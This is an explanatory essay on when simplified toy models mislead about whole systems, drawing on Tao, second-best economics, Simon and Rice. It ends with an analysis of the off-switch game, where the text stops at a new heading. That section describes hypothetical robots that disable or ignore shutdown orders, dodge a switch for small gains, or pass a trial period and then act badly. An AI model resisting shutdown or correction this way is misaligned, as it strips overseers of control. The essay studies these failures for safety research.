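# When simplified toy models mislead about whole AI systems

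## What is a toy model, and what is the plan to study parts and then combine them?

A toy model is a deliberately simplified version of the system researchers want to understand, which this report calls the full system. Researchers build toy models because they are easier to analyse. Physicists study magnets with the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and respond only to their neighbours. Economists represent a national economy with two crossing curves. AI researchers similarly describe an ideal decision-maker in a few lines of algebra, train a network small enough to draw on one sheet of paper, or test an AI model in a fictional office where it faces a single temptation. They hope their findings transfer, meaning that what is true of the toy model is also true of the full system. Whether findings transfer depends a good deal on what the toy model leaves out.

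A driver wants to reach a village on the far side of a narrow channel. One road is 40 kilometres long and crosses by ferry, and the other is 90 kilometres long and crosses by bridge. She assumes a steady 60 kilometres an hour, gets 40 minutes against 90, and picks the ferry. The steady speed is an idealisation, which is an assumption a modeller makes on purpose while knowing it is false. It puts her estimate off by perhaps five minutes either way. Leaving out the ferry's timetable causes a much larger error. If the boat sails every two hours, a driver who turns up at random waits an hour on average, which brings the short route to about 100 minutes before counting the crossing, so the bridge was the better choice. The timetable is a load-bearing component, meaning a part whose removal changes the answer and not only its precision.

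A part that matters for one question may not matter for another. If the driver wants to know which road burns less petrol, she can ignore the timetable, because a parked car burns none. So we have to say what we want to find out before we can list the parts of a system that matter.

In a June 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*), the mathematician Terence Tao gave two examples from physics. To work out the orbit of Mars or the Moon, an astronomer can treat each body as a single point of mass, because details such as the Moon's seismology and the exact distribution of its mass hardly matter. A weather forecaster who gives Los Angeles one temperature and one wind speed runs into problems, because the air's behavior at very fine scales affects its behavior at large ones. Both simplifications treat something large and detailed as a single unit, and you can't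 tell from the simplified version alone whether it will work.

### Ten difficulties, one at a time

In the same interview, Tao also described his approach to hard problems, which he calls "cheating strategically". If a problem has many dimensions, he solves it in one dimension first. If a formula has a main term and a small error term, he pretends the error term is zero. (He calls this a spherical-cow assumption, after the old joke about a physicist who can help a dairy farmer only if the cows are spherical and live in a vacuum.) If ten things make a problem difficult, he finds a version that switches off nine of them, since switching off all ten would leave nothing to learn. Once he has learned to handle the remaining difficulty, he switches it off, switches another on, and solves again. He starts to combine the difficulties, a few at a time, only after he has dealt with all ten separately.

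The divide-and-combine strategy is to study each difficulty or part in its own toy model, then combine the results into an account of the whole.

Mathematicians can work like this partly because they are free to change the problem. Tao pointed out that an engineer who has to bridge a river can't decide to bridge it somewhere else, or to build in paper instead of steel. A mathematician can, and may as well begin by assuming an infinite budget and an unlimited workforce. If the bridge can be built under those conditions, the mathematician keeps the infinite budget, makes the workforce finite and tries again. Mathematicians know that most of these early assumptions are absurd, but use them to find out whether any rough approach might work.

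A mathematician who cheats by simplifying a problem must eventually remove the cheats, because a theorem about the original problem needs a proof about the original problem. Tao's account of his work with the mathematician Ben Green shows how hard this can be. Their theorem states that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced runs of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Green had already proved a similar result for runs of three, but his techniques didn't extend to longer runs. Tao had techniques that did, provided that a certain set related to the primes behaved randomly enough, and he asked Green to prove that it did. Green replied that nobody could prove anything so strong and offered a weaker property, which was too weak for Tao to use. They negotiated until they found a property that Green could prove and Tao could use. Each half of the proof had looked tractable while the person working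 on it could assume whatever he liked about the other half, and most of the difficulty was in making the two halves fit together.

Mathematicians can now use a computer for some of the work of checking that the parts of a proof fit together. Lean is a programming language in which software verifies every step of a proof. Tao recalled a theorem containing the constant 12, which about 20 people took three weeks to write out in Lean. Someone then found a way to improve the 12 to an 11. The team changed the number in the headline statement and ran the checker. Most of the lines still passed, the checker marked the few that failed in red, and the team repaired them within a day or two. A proof written this way consists of small pieces, each of which depends on a short, explicit list of earlier ones, so a contributor can work on one piece without understanding the rest. Even so, Tao said in 2025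 that mathematicians could divide only a few projects this way.

Ten difficulties, each on or off, give 1,024 versions of a problem, and the strategy begins with ten of them. If the difficulties don't interact, those ten are enough for the merging stage. But the effect of one difficulty may depend on whether another is present, as with the ferry. On an open road, driving a little faster always saves a little time, but with a ferry ahead it may save nothing, or two hours. Ten difficulties make 45 pairs, any of which might behave in a way that neither member does alone, and groups of three might do the same. Tao compared the strategy to the fight scene in a Hong Kong action film, where a hundred goons surround the hero and then attack him one by one. He added that goons who fought more intelligently would attack all at once and win.

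The choice of what to switch off can go wrong in mathematics too. In a moving fluid, viscosity calms the motion, while the fluid also carries its own energy from place to place and may concentrate it. The Soviet mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya showed in the 1960s that in two dimensions the speed never becomes infinite. According to Tao, this is because the two effects stay about equally strong in two dimensions, even at the smallest scales. In three dimensions, the carrying effect outgrows the calming one as the scale shrinks. Dropping a dimension, the first cheat on Tao's list, therefore removes most of what makes the problem hard. But people who know the field can see from the three-dimensional equations that the two-dimensional proof doesn't apply to them. Tao has also studied a modified version of those equations to find out which kinds of proof could never work.

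### Neural networks

Researchers who apply this strategy to AI mostly study neural networks. Nobody writes down in advance how a neural network should do its job, so these researchers have no written description to consult.

A neural network is a program made up of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer of neurons. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often many millions of times. No person picks the final values, so when training ends, the developers have a working network but know very little about which part does what.

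The transformer is the network design behind current AI assistants. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Its characteristic part is the attention head. For each token, an attention head scores tokens in the text for relevance (in an assistant, only that token and the ones before it) and brings in information from them, weighted by those scores. One head might help link "it" to the noun it stands for. A transformer runs many heads side by side in each layer, follows them with a block of ordinary neurons, and stacks dozens of such layers. A large language model is a large neural network, now nearly always a transformer, trained to predict text one token at a time. It can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning.

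These networks have grown more than a millionfold, from 60,000 parameters in LeNet in 1998 to 70 billion in Llama 3 in 2024, according to *Not playing around*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The essay defends going the other way, to models with two or three neurons. It borrows Jorge Luis Borges's parable of map-makers who draw a map as large as their kingdom, which is flawless and useless. Its practical argument is that researchers can use small models to test methods for finding out what the parts of a network do. If a researcher tries such a method on a network with billions of parameters, nobody can tell whether the answer is right, because nobody knows independently how the network works. In a network of three neurons, the researcher can work out the truth by hand and see whether the method finds it.

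One of the essay's examples concerns ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Researchers studied a network with a single hidden neuron (one between the input and the output) and showed that silencing one neuron or one connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how the network works. They proposed silencing parts in different combinations, and later applied this method to a model with 56 billion parameters. The example supports the use of toy models, since, as The Transmitter notes, the method would have been hard to develop on a complicated network. But it also casts doubt on trying to understand a network one part at a time, because an approach that fails with one hidden neuron seems unlikely to work with billions of parameters.

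### The objection about missing parts

A sharper doubt about toy models comes from LessWrong, an online forum where people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) argue in public. It appeared under a short note by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about alignment. The note drew on the same interview with Tao, particularly the idea of an obstruction, which is an example that rules out a whole class of methods for solving a problem. Benson-Tilsen complained that many alignment researchers pursue methods that people already more or less know can't reach the hard part.

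A commenter replied with a thought about toy models. The usual reasoning, the commenter wrote, is that results come more easily in simplified versions, and that one can later combine the separate models into a single account of everything. Sometimes the opposite happens. A toy setup that lacks load-bearing parts can lead researchers to an overly complicated model that only confuses them. Put the missing parts back, so that the setup itself becomes more complex, and the feature they were struggling to explain may follow almost trivially. The commenter did not conclude that people should give up toy models, and called the balance a tricky one. (Benson-Tilsen agreed and went further, holding that minds are to a large extent holistic, so that their parts behave differently when someone studies them alone.)

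The commenter claims only that this sometimes happens, and gives no particular case. But if the claim is right even occasionally, it undercuts the usual reason for building a toy model, which is that the simpler thing should be easier to explain. It also separates two kinds of simplicity that people tend to confuse, a setup with few parts and an explanation with few special assumptions. Ockham's razor, the old rule of preferring the simpler explanation, concerns only the explanation. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, asks whether science should keep relying on that rule as heavily as it has. The LessWrong commenter, if anything, supports the rule, and wants the simpler explanation even if it requires a more complicated setup.

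Johannes Kepler's work on the planets partly illustrates the commenter's point. As Tao told it on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kepler had a beautiful theory based on the Platonic solids, but the observations disagreed with it by around 10%. He spent years trying fudges, moving the circles around, before he worked out that the orbits are ellipses. A circle is an ellipse with one number, its eccentricity, fixed at zero, and letting that number vary makes the fudges unnecessary. The comparison is loose because Kepler believed in his circles, whereas someone who builds a toy model knows that it is false.

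### Four ways to be misled

The claim that toy models mislead can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others. The example of the driver and her ferry can illustrate all four.

A toy model can be imprecise. For example, a model that predicts an arrival time by assuming a steady speed of 60 kilometres an hour might be off by a few minutes. People who build models accept such errors, and usually add a correction or state a margin of error.

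A toy model can also give the wrong answer. Without the timetable, the driver calculates that the ferry is the better choice, and allowing for a five-minute margin of error wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Measuring speeds and distances more carefully would only have made her more confident in the wrong choice. To catch an error like this, someone has to test the same question on both the toy model and the full system, or at least a version with the missing part restored, and compare the answers.

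The commenter on LessWrong had a different worry, that a theory would grow too complicated. An analyst who has never heard of the ferry might have only a record of when cars set out and when they reached the village. The cars arrive in bunches, two hours apart. Drivers who set out 50 minutes apart can arrive together, while two who set out a minute apart can arrive two hours apart. The analyst could eventually fit all this, perhaps with waves of traffic and a speed that depends on the minute of departure, and the theory might even predict quite well. Nothing in the data would force the analyst to drop it, even though one line of the ferry's timetable could replace the whole theory.

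Lastly, a toy model can miss something that exists only in the whole. A model of one car on an empty road can't show a traffic jam, even if it is perfectly accurate about that car and includes nothing unnecessary. Even The Transmitter's defence of tiny networks grants that toy models miss some phenomena for this reason. In deep networks that process images, successive layers seem to represent edges, then shapes, then whole objects, and the smallest toy models are too small to contain such a sequence.

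## How can leaving out a part give a wrong answer instead of a rough one?

Imagine a patient who can take medicine A, medicine B or both, and a doctor who scores the result on a simple scale where zero means no change:

outcome = 3A + 2B − 6AB

Here A is 1 if the patient takes medicine A and 0 if not, and B works the same way. One team tests medicine A alone and correctly finds that it adds 3 points. Another tests medicine B alone and correctly finds that it adds 2. Adding their results gives an expected score of 5 for a patient who takes both, but the actual score is 3 + 2 − 6 = −1, which is worse than taking neither.

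The −6AB term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on whether another part is present. Neither team could have found it, because AB is zero whenever either medicine is missing. More precise measurements would still have left their total 6 points too high.

Interactions don't always do this much damage. If the interaction subtracted 0.5 points instead of 6, the pair would score 4.5, and 5 would be a decent rough answer. If it subtracted 3, the pair would score 2. Leaving it out would still give the right answer about whether taking both medicines is better than taking neither, but the wrong answer about whether a patient already on medicine A should add medicine B, since adding it would lower their score from 3 to 2.

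Starting with the whole and removing one part at a time, as a simple ablation study does, doesn't avoid the problem. The patient on both medicines scores −1. Stopping B raises the score to 3, so B seems to do 4 points of harm. Stopping A raises it to 2, so A seems to do 3 points of harm. Adding these figures gives 7 points of harm, but the patient is only 1 point down, and each medicine helps when taken alone.

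Ten parts can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and studying each part alone tests none of them. Testing all 45 pairs would still leave 968 larger combinations untested, so it would miss a 10-point effect that appeared only when a patient took three medicines together. This count doesn't show how many combinations matter in a real system. Perhaps very few do, but one was enough to make the prediction here wrong.

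### When the other rules stop being good rules

Economists have studied a version of this problem that concerns advice. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of second best, a theorem about situations where the best possible outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met. They proved that the remaining conditions, even if attainable, are "in general, no longer desirable" (quoted in Wiens 2019, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*).

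In the medicine example, the best score is 3, which the patient gets by taking A and avoiding B. If the pharmacy runs out of A, avoiding B gives a score of 0, but taking it gives 2. With a partial dose of A, a full dose of B adds 2 − 6A points, so B helps when the patient takes less than a third of the full dose of A, and avoiding B is good advice only above that level.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives a more everyday example. A cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate shouldn't carry on with the rest of a chocolate cake recipe, and would do better to choose another recipe or go to a bakery. This is unsurprising, but Wiens points out that the theorem also covers smoother cases, in which a small change to one ingredient makes only a small difference to the result. The theorem shows that even in those cases the option closest to the ideal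 may not be the next best, though people naturally assume it is.

*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises a tariff example from the original paper. A small country makes one good and imports two others at fixed prices. One import carries a tariff that nobody can remove, and the government has to choose a tariff for the other. The right choice depends on how people use the goods and is not necessarily zero, even though the country would do best with no tariffs at all.

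Suppose the import with the fixed tariff is batteries. If the other import is torches, which people use with batteries, the government should subsidise torches, because the tariff has left people buying too few batteries. If the other import competes with both batteries and the home-made good, it should have a tariff, but a lower one than batteries. If people use the other import with the home-made good, it should have a higher tariff than batteries, because people already buy too much of the home-made good. An adviser who looked at the second import alone would recommend no tariff or subsidy in all three cases.

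The proof shows where these reversals come from. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the thing to maximise, such as a country's welfare, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 express the limits on how much of each good the country can have at once. Write Fᵢ for the gain in F from a little more of good i, and Gᵢ for how much of the limit that extra amount uses up. At the best point, for every good i,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

In words, the rate at which people would willingly swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Suppose something forces this condition to fail for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. When Lipsey and Lancaster maximised F again under this constraint, every remaining condition had an additional factor on its right-hand side. This factor depends on terms such as F₁ᵢ, which measures how the gain from good 1 changes as people get more of good i. If we treat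 the medicine formula as F, the corresponding term is −6.

The old conditions still hold only if the extra factor equals 1. According to Wiens, later economists showed that this happens only when F and G are separable, meaning roughly that they split into pieces that don't affect one another. Lipsey agrees that there can be no second-best effects between two parts of an economy that don't interact, but he knows of few cases, if any, where someone has demonstrated such a separation in a real economy.

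The second-best theorem has limits that people who cite it often overlook. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that it concerns ratios, and doesn't imply that the best achievable state must differ from the ideal in every respect. It also assumes that the good things in question trade off against each other. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the whole theory as a blackboard exercise that doesn't help with real public issues. Lipsey doubts that anyone could calculate a second-best optimum for a whole economy. He recommends that governments use evidence and a good deal of judgement to look for piecemeal improvements in particular situations.

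Another economist, Ng, defends the piecemeal approach more strongly. He argues that when policymakers can reach neither the best outcome nor the second best, they should, under quite general conditions, still meet the ideal conditions one by one. Lipsey disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012). As he restates it, the theorem's lesson is that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context.

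It isn't clear how far this applies to scientific models. The theorem is about choosing the best option, but toy models are often used to predict or explain something. Wiens argues that the mathematics applies wherever people have to trade off competing criteria, and suggests the choice between scientific theories as a possible case. Daoust (2024) cautions that it is still unclear how the mathematical model applies to norms for forming beliefs. The theorem applies most directly to toy models that researchers use to find the best rule or design, such as the off-switch game, a formal model of whether an AI would let a person shut it down.

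### When parts can safely be studied alone

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised on the safety of high-risk technologies in many industries, has listed what people assume when they analyse the parts of a system separately. Writers on AI safety have repeated her list, and argue that neural networks are complex systems of the kind that break it. The assumptions are:

- Taking the system apart does not distort its properties.
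- Each part operates independently.
- Each part acts the same when examined alone as it does in the whole.
- The parts are not subject to feedback loops or nonlinear interactions.
- Analysts can examine the interactions between parts two at a time.

The two medicines break the first four of these, and a three-medicine effect would break the fifth. But the list, taken literally, would rule out almost every real system, including many that people have understood well by studying their parts. Parts are rarely fully independent, so we need to know how much independence is enough.

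Herbert Simon, a social scientist who also worked on early AI, answered this question in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). One of his examples is a safe with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 99. A thief trying combinations at random would need an average of about fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each, and open the safe after about 500. The divide-and-combine strategy works so well here because each click depends on only one dial. In a safe without this fault, the thief learns nothing about any dial until all ten are right.

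Most systems fall somewhere between the faulty safe and the sound one. Simon imagines a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has its own temperature. A few hours later, the temperatures within each room have nearly evened out, though large differences between rooms may remain. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

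Suppose there are two equal rooms, and that a temperature gap between cubicles halves every half hour while a gap between the rooms halves every two days. If both gaps start at 10 degrees, then after five hours the gap between cubicles is about a hundredth of a degree and the gap between the rooms is still 9.3 degrees. A physicist who ignored one room would be wrong about the other's average temperature by around a third of a degree at that point, and by more than four degrees after a week. Ignoring the leaky wall between the rooms is reasonable for a question about this afternoon, but a model used to predict next week's temperatures has to include it.

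Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. If we put the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles in a table and sort the cubicles by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal and the rest are zero or small. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had published the underlying mathematics a year earlier. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building over the long run.

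The divide-and-combine strategy is safe when the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts, and the question concerns a period too short for the weak links to have much effect. Over longer periods, researchers have to put the weak links back, although they may need only a summary of each part to do so. They also have to draw the boundaries in the right places. A physicist who treated each cubicle as a separate part would make wrong predictions within the hour. The two medicines fail the condition because the link between them is larger than the effect of either one, so a researcher should treat them as a single part and test them together.

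Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but believed that they are common in nature. He argued that complex things evolve much faster if they can build on smaller assemblies that are already stable, so most of the complex things we find are made of such assemblies. But he found an exception in his main example from economics. The price of a good depends mostly on a few other prices and some overall averages, but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly every industry.

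Simon also remarked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems without this layered structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, the systems scientists understand best are a biased sample, and success with them is weaker evidence about other systems than it looks. Simon's evolutionary argument doesn't obviously cover neural networks either, since training adjusts all of a network's parameters together instead of joining finished pieces. A trained network might still be nearly decomposable, but researchers would have to measure that.

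*Complex systems* (2011), a blog post about social science, quotes Simon's view that in a complex system the whole is more than the sum of its parts, in a practical rather than metaphysical sense. The two medicines fit this description. Their interaction is an ordinary fact about the pair, which researchers can measure by testing them together.

### Can a modeller keep the falsehoods out of harm's way?

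Every toy model contains false assumptions. The philosopher Collin Rice thinks the usual defence of them, that they concern things that don't matter, often fails. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) identifies three assumptions behind this defence. The first is that the real system splits into features that are relevant to the question and features that aren't. The second is that the model splits into accurate and inaccurate parts whose contributions we can tell apart. The third is that the accurate parts describe what is relevant and the inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant.

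A driver's estimate of travel time on a road with no ferry meets all three conditions. The distance is accurate and relevant. The assumption of a steady speed is false but makes little difference, and the driver could replace it with a record of real speeds without changing the distance.

Rice quotes several philosophers who defend idealisations in this way. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober wrote in 2002 that an idealisation is harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the predicted value much. Michael Strevens divides an idealised model into the factors that make a difference to the outcome and the idealisations, which serve to indicate the factors that don't. Michael Weisberg describes a kind of modelling that includes only the core causal factors. All of them would allow a frictionless surface in a model where friction barely affects the result. Rice doesn't dispute that some models work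 like this, but he denies that most of the best ones do.

He disputes two assumptions, that the model splits into relevant and irrelevant features and that the model and the real system map onto each other. He doesn't dispute that the real system splits this way. He thinks people could object to that assumption too, but he would rather not tie an account of models to a claim about how the world is built.

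Rice uses the ideal gas law to argue against the idea that models split into accurate and inaccurate parts. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to the amount of it (R is a constant). The theory behind it assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another, and move at random with statistically independent velocities. No real gas is like that. Rice thinks there is no good answer to what the law would look like without these assumptions, or to which accurate part would remain. The assumptions let physicists describe the molecules' velocities with a bell curve and average over them, so dropping the assumptions also removes the mathematics that produces the explanation.

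There is a partial answer, which physicists have had since 1873. The van der Waals equation adds one correction for the size of molecules and another for the attraction between them:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Setting a and b to zero gives the ideal gas law, so physicists can correct two of its false assumptions separately and see how much each one matters. For ordinary air, neither matters much. But physicists still have to average over a vast number of randomly moving molecules, so Rice's argument holds up better for the statistical assumptions than for the other two.

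Simon also mentions gases as systems that are easy to divide into parts, because molecules in a thin gas hardly affect one another. This is compatible with Rice's claim about the theory of gases, since a system may divide neatly into parts even though a good theory of it doesn't divide neatly into true and false statements.

Rice's other main example comes from genetics. Suppose a gene has two versions, which make up shares p and q of all the copies in a population. The Hardy-Weinberg model predicts that after a round of random mating, p² of individuals will carry two copies of the first version, 2pq one of each, and q² two copies of the second. If p is 0.7, those shares are 49%, 42% and 9%, and the model predicts that they will stay the same in every later generation. The model assumes an infinitely large population with no selection, mutation or migration. Rice objects that these factors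 do affect how real populations evolve. Every real population is finite, for instance, so chance alone will shift the shares, an effect biologists call genetic drift. Even if we could separate the model's false parts from its true ones, the false parts would still distort features that make a difference.

How much difference drift makes depends on the size of the population. In a group of ten animals with p at 0.7, chance will typically move p by about ten percentage points in a single generation. In a population of a million, the change will be about 0.03 of a point. Elgin and Sober's standard sensibly counts the assumption of an infinite population as a serious error for the ten animals and a harmless one for the million, at least over a few generations. Rice is right that drift is never exactly zero, but his opponents' argument only requires it to be small.

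He gives them a harder case, which is models that get the main causes badly wrong and still explain something. Some biologists explain an animal's behaviour by calculating the best strategy available to it. Their model of selection leaves out time and assumes that offspring exactly resemble their parents. Real selection is nothing like this, and selection is supposed to be the main cause of the behaviour. Yet the calculation can correctly show how the behaviour would change if food became scarcer or predators more common.

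Rice concludes that heavily distorted models can explain if they get this kind of dependence right. He thinks they often can because of universality, which means that very different systems may show the same large-scale behaviour. So finding a false assumption about something important in a toy model doesn't by itself show that the model's answer is wrong. But Rice's view creates a problem for anyone who plans to combine toy models later. If a model's success can't be credited to its accurate parts, researchers don't know which parts to carry over into the combined account, even when every separate model gives the right answer.

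Elgin and Sober's standard suggests a practical test, which is to replace a false assumption with a true one and see whether the prediction changes. (Robustness analysis, in which researchers compare models built on different assumptions, is a related test.) Restoring the ferry's timetable changes the driver's prediction by an hour, so leaving it out wasn't harmless. The test can fail when assumptions interact and researchers correct only one at a time. Suppose a model of a house treats a back door with two locks as a solid wall. Unlocking either lock alone lets nobody in, so a researcher who tried them one by one would conclude that neither matters, even though unlocking both opens the door.

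## Can a formal model of an AI reverse its verdict when a missing part is restored?

Since 2016, researchers have restored missing parts to the off-switch game, a small model of an AI, to see whether its result changes. The game has two players and three opening moves, so a reader can redo most of the calculations by hand.

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a robot would have an incentive to be corrigible without being programmed to obey. Its answer, stated as a theorem, is that the robot should be unsure what people want.

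### The original game

Imagine a robot assistant that is thinking of booking its owner a non-refundable holiday. Let U be what the booking is worth to her. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but its designers have built it to get her the best result it can. It has three options:

- It can book the holiday without asking, which gives her U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it tells her the plan and waits. She then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

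If she is perfectly rational, she allows the booking when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring gives her whichever is larger, U or 0. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold for the averages over everything the robot thinks possible:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

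Here E means the probability-weighted average. The left side is what the robot expects from deferring, and the right side is what it expects from the better of acting and switching itself off. So deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the holiday's value, U, is equally likely to be +10 or −8. Booking without asking is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 5 on average, because half the time the owner approves a holiday worth 10 and half the time she prevents a bad one, which leaves a value of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the free information is the owner's decision, from which the robot learns whether the holiday is a good idea.

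The argument works only because the owner's decision depends on U. If lightning destroyed the robot half the time, regardless of what the holiday was worth, waiting for the storm to pass would be worth 0.5 and booking at once would be worth 1. A robot that treats its owner's decision as random in the same way has no reason to wait for her.

### A human who makes mistakes

The first part to restore is human error. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p, she approves a good holiday with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Deferring is then worth

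½ × 10 × (1 − p) − ½ × 8 × p = 5 − 9p

This falls below 1, the value of booking without asking, once p exceeds 4/9. An owner who is wrong 44% of the time is barely more reliable than a coin flip, so in this example the theorem's conclusion holds for all but very unreliable owners, even though its assumption of a perfect human is false.

The case for deferring is much weaker if the robot is confident. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 99% chance that the holiday is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth −8. Booking at once is now worth 9.82 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 9.98p, so if the owner makes mistakes more than about 0.8% of the time, the robot should book without asking. The effect of human error depends on how uncertain the robot is, so this is an interaction in the sense used earlier. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of a mistake makes deferring the worse choice.

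Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this and put it in the paper. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which plainly shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also derived a formula for how much better deferring is than the next best option, on the assumption that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

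Responsiveness here means how sharply the human's chance of approving the action rises with U, averaged over the robot's beliefs. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if people pressed the switch at random. Greater uncertainty increases the first term, and a more erratic human reduces it.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the bell curve and the original paper's particular rule for human mistakes are unrealistic, and they redid the analysis without them. Their objection applies to the formula but not to the theorem about rational humans, which needs neither assumption. In a more recent version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends signals about her preferences and the robot uses machine learning to estimate them. The conclusions are much the same. The robot never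 disables the switch if the human is fully rational, and if she isn't, it could leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what its owner wants is no use to her. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The basic game can't show this last effect because it has only one action.

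The original game also leaves out the annoyance of being questioned and the possibility of repeated rounds, and restoring these parts can change the answer too. If each question lowers the owner's payoff by c, then deferring to a perfect owner is worth 5 − c in the first holiday example, and the robot should still ask as long as c is below 4. The robot that is 99% sure should ask only if c is no more than 0.08. We'd expect a robot to be that confident after many rounds, since it will usually become less uncertain as it keeps asking and learning. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined the assumptions of a single round, a rational human and free feedback, and found that minor changes to them can produce robots that resist correction. They warn against assuming that formal results like this one transfer to real systems. But they think that behaviour close to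 corrigible might prevent the worst outcomes, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

### A robot with the wrong idea of what people want

In all these versions, the robot may be unsure what its owner wants, but the range of possibilities it considers is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is.)

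In the holiday example, suppose a programmer makes a sign error, so that the robot reads −8 as +8. The robot now believes the holiday is worth either +10 or +8, so it expects booking without asking to be worth 9. It is still uncertain about U, but it is certain that the holiday is a good idea. It calculates that deferring to a perfect owner would also be worth 9, and that deferring to one who makes mistakes 1% of the time would be worth 8.91, so it books. The true average value of booking is still 1, so the owner gets 1 on average instead of the 5 she could have had.

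Carey's own example has higher stakes. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which makes the risky action worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its formula where the minus should be, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. The other games can add at most 1.9, since none is worth more than 2, so the average is negative no matter what the human does.

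Adding an off switch doesn't help. Partway through the risky action, the human can order the robot to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it ignores any such order.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the risky one. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can complete the risky action without passing the point where the order can reach it, it will do so, because it knows that people occasionally press the switch by mistake. The average is then negative again.

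If the designers offer a large reward for shutting down, the working robots shut down too and nobody gains anything. The designers can instead set the reward to match exactly what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, so that it has no reason to prefer either outcome. Any small loss or gain from avoiding the switch then decides what the robot does. It lets the human use the switch if avoiding it would mean a small loss, but avoids it if it could gain a little, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts for something else.

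The original theorem doesn't cover these cases because it requires the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences to be correct. Carey agrees that it would apply if the designers had made no errors. But he objects that an off switch is a last resort for when a system is already ignoring its operators, and at that point the designers can't safely assume that everything else is right. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if much of its other programming is wrong. He thinks such a system could probably still use the CIRL framework.

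The robot may not be able to detect its own errors. Carey discusses a proposal in which it obeys the human for a trial period and afterwards acts independently only if it has predicted her choices well. He imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. The human keeps choosing the good action and the robot keeps predicting that label correctly, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action for ever.

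A comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* partly defends CIRL, arguing that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others, and that Carey's result did not lead many people to abandon the framework. This is a fair reply to the claim that CIRL is worthless, but a weaker reply to Carey, because badly implemented systems are the ones people most need to switch off.

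### A robot that knows things the human doesn't

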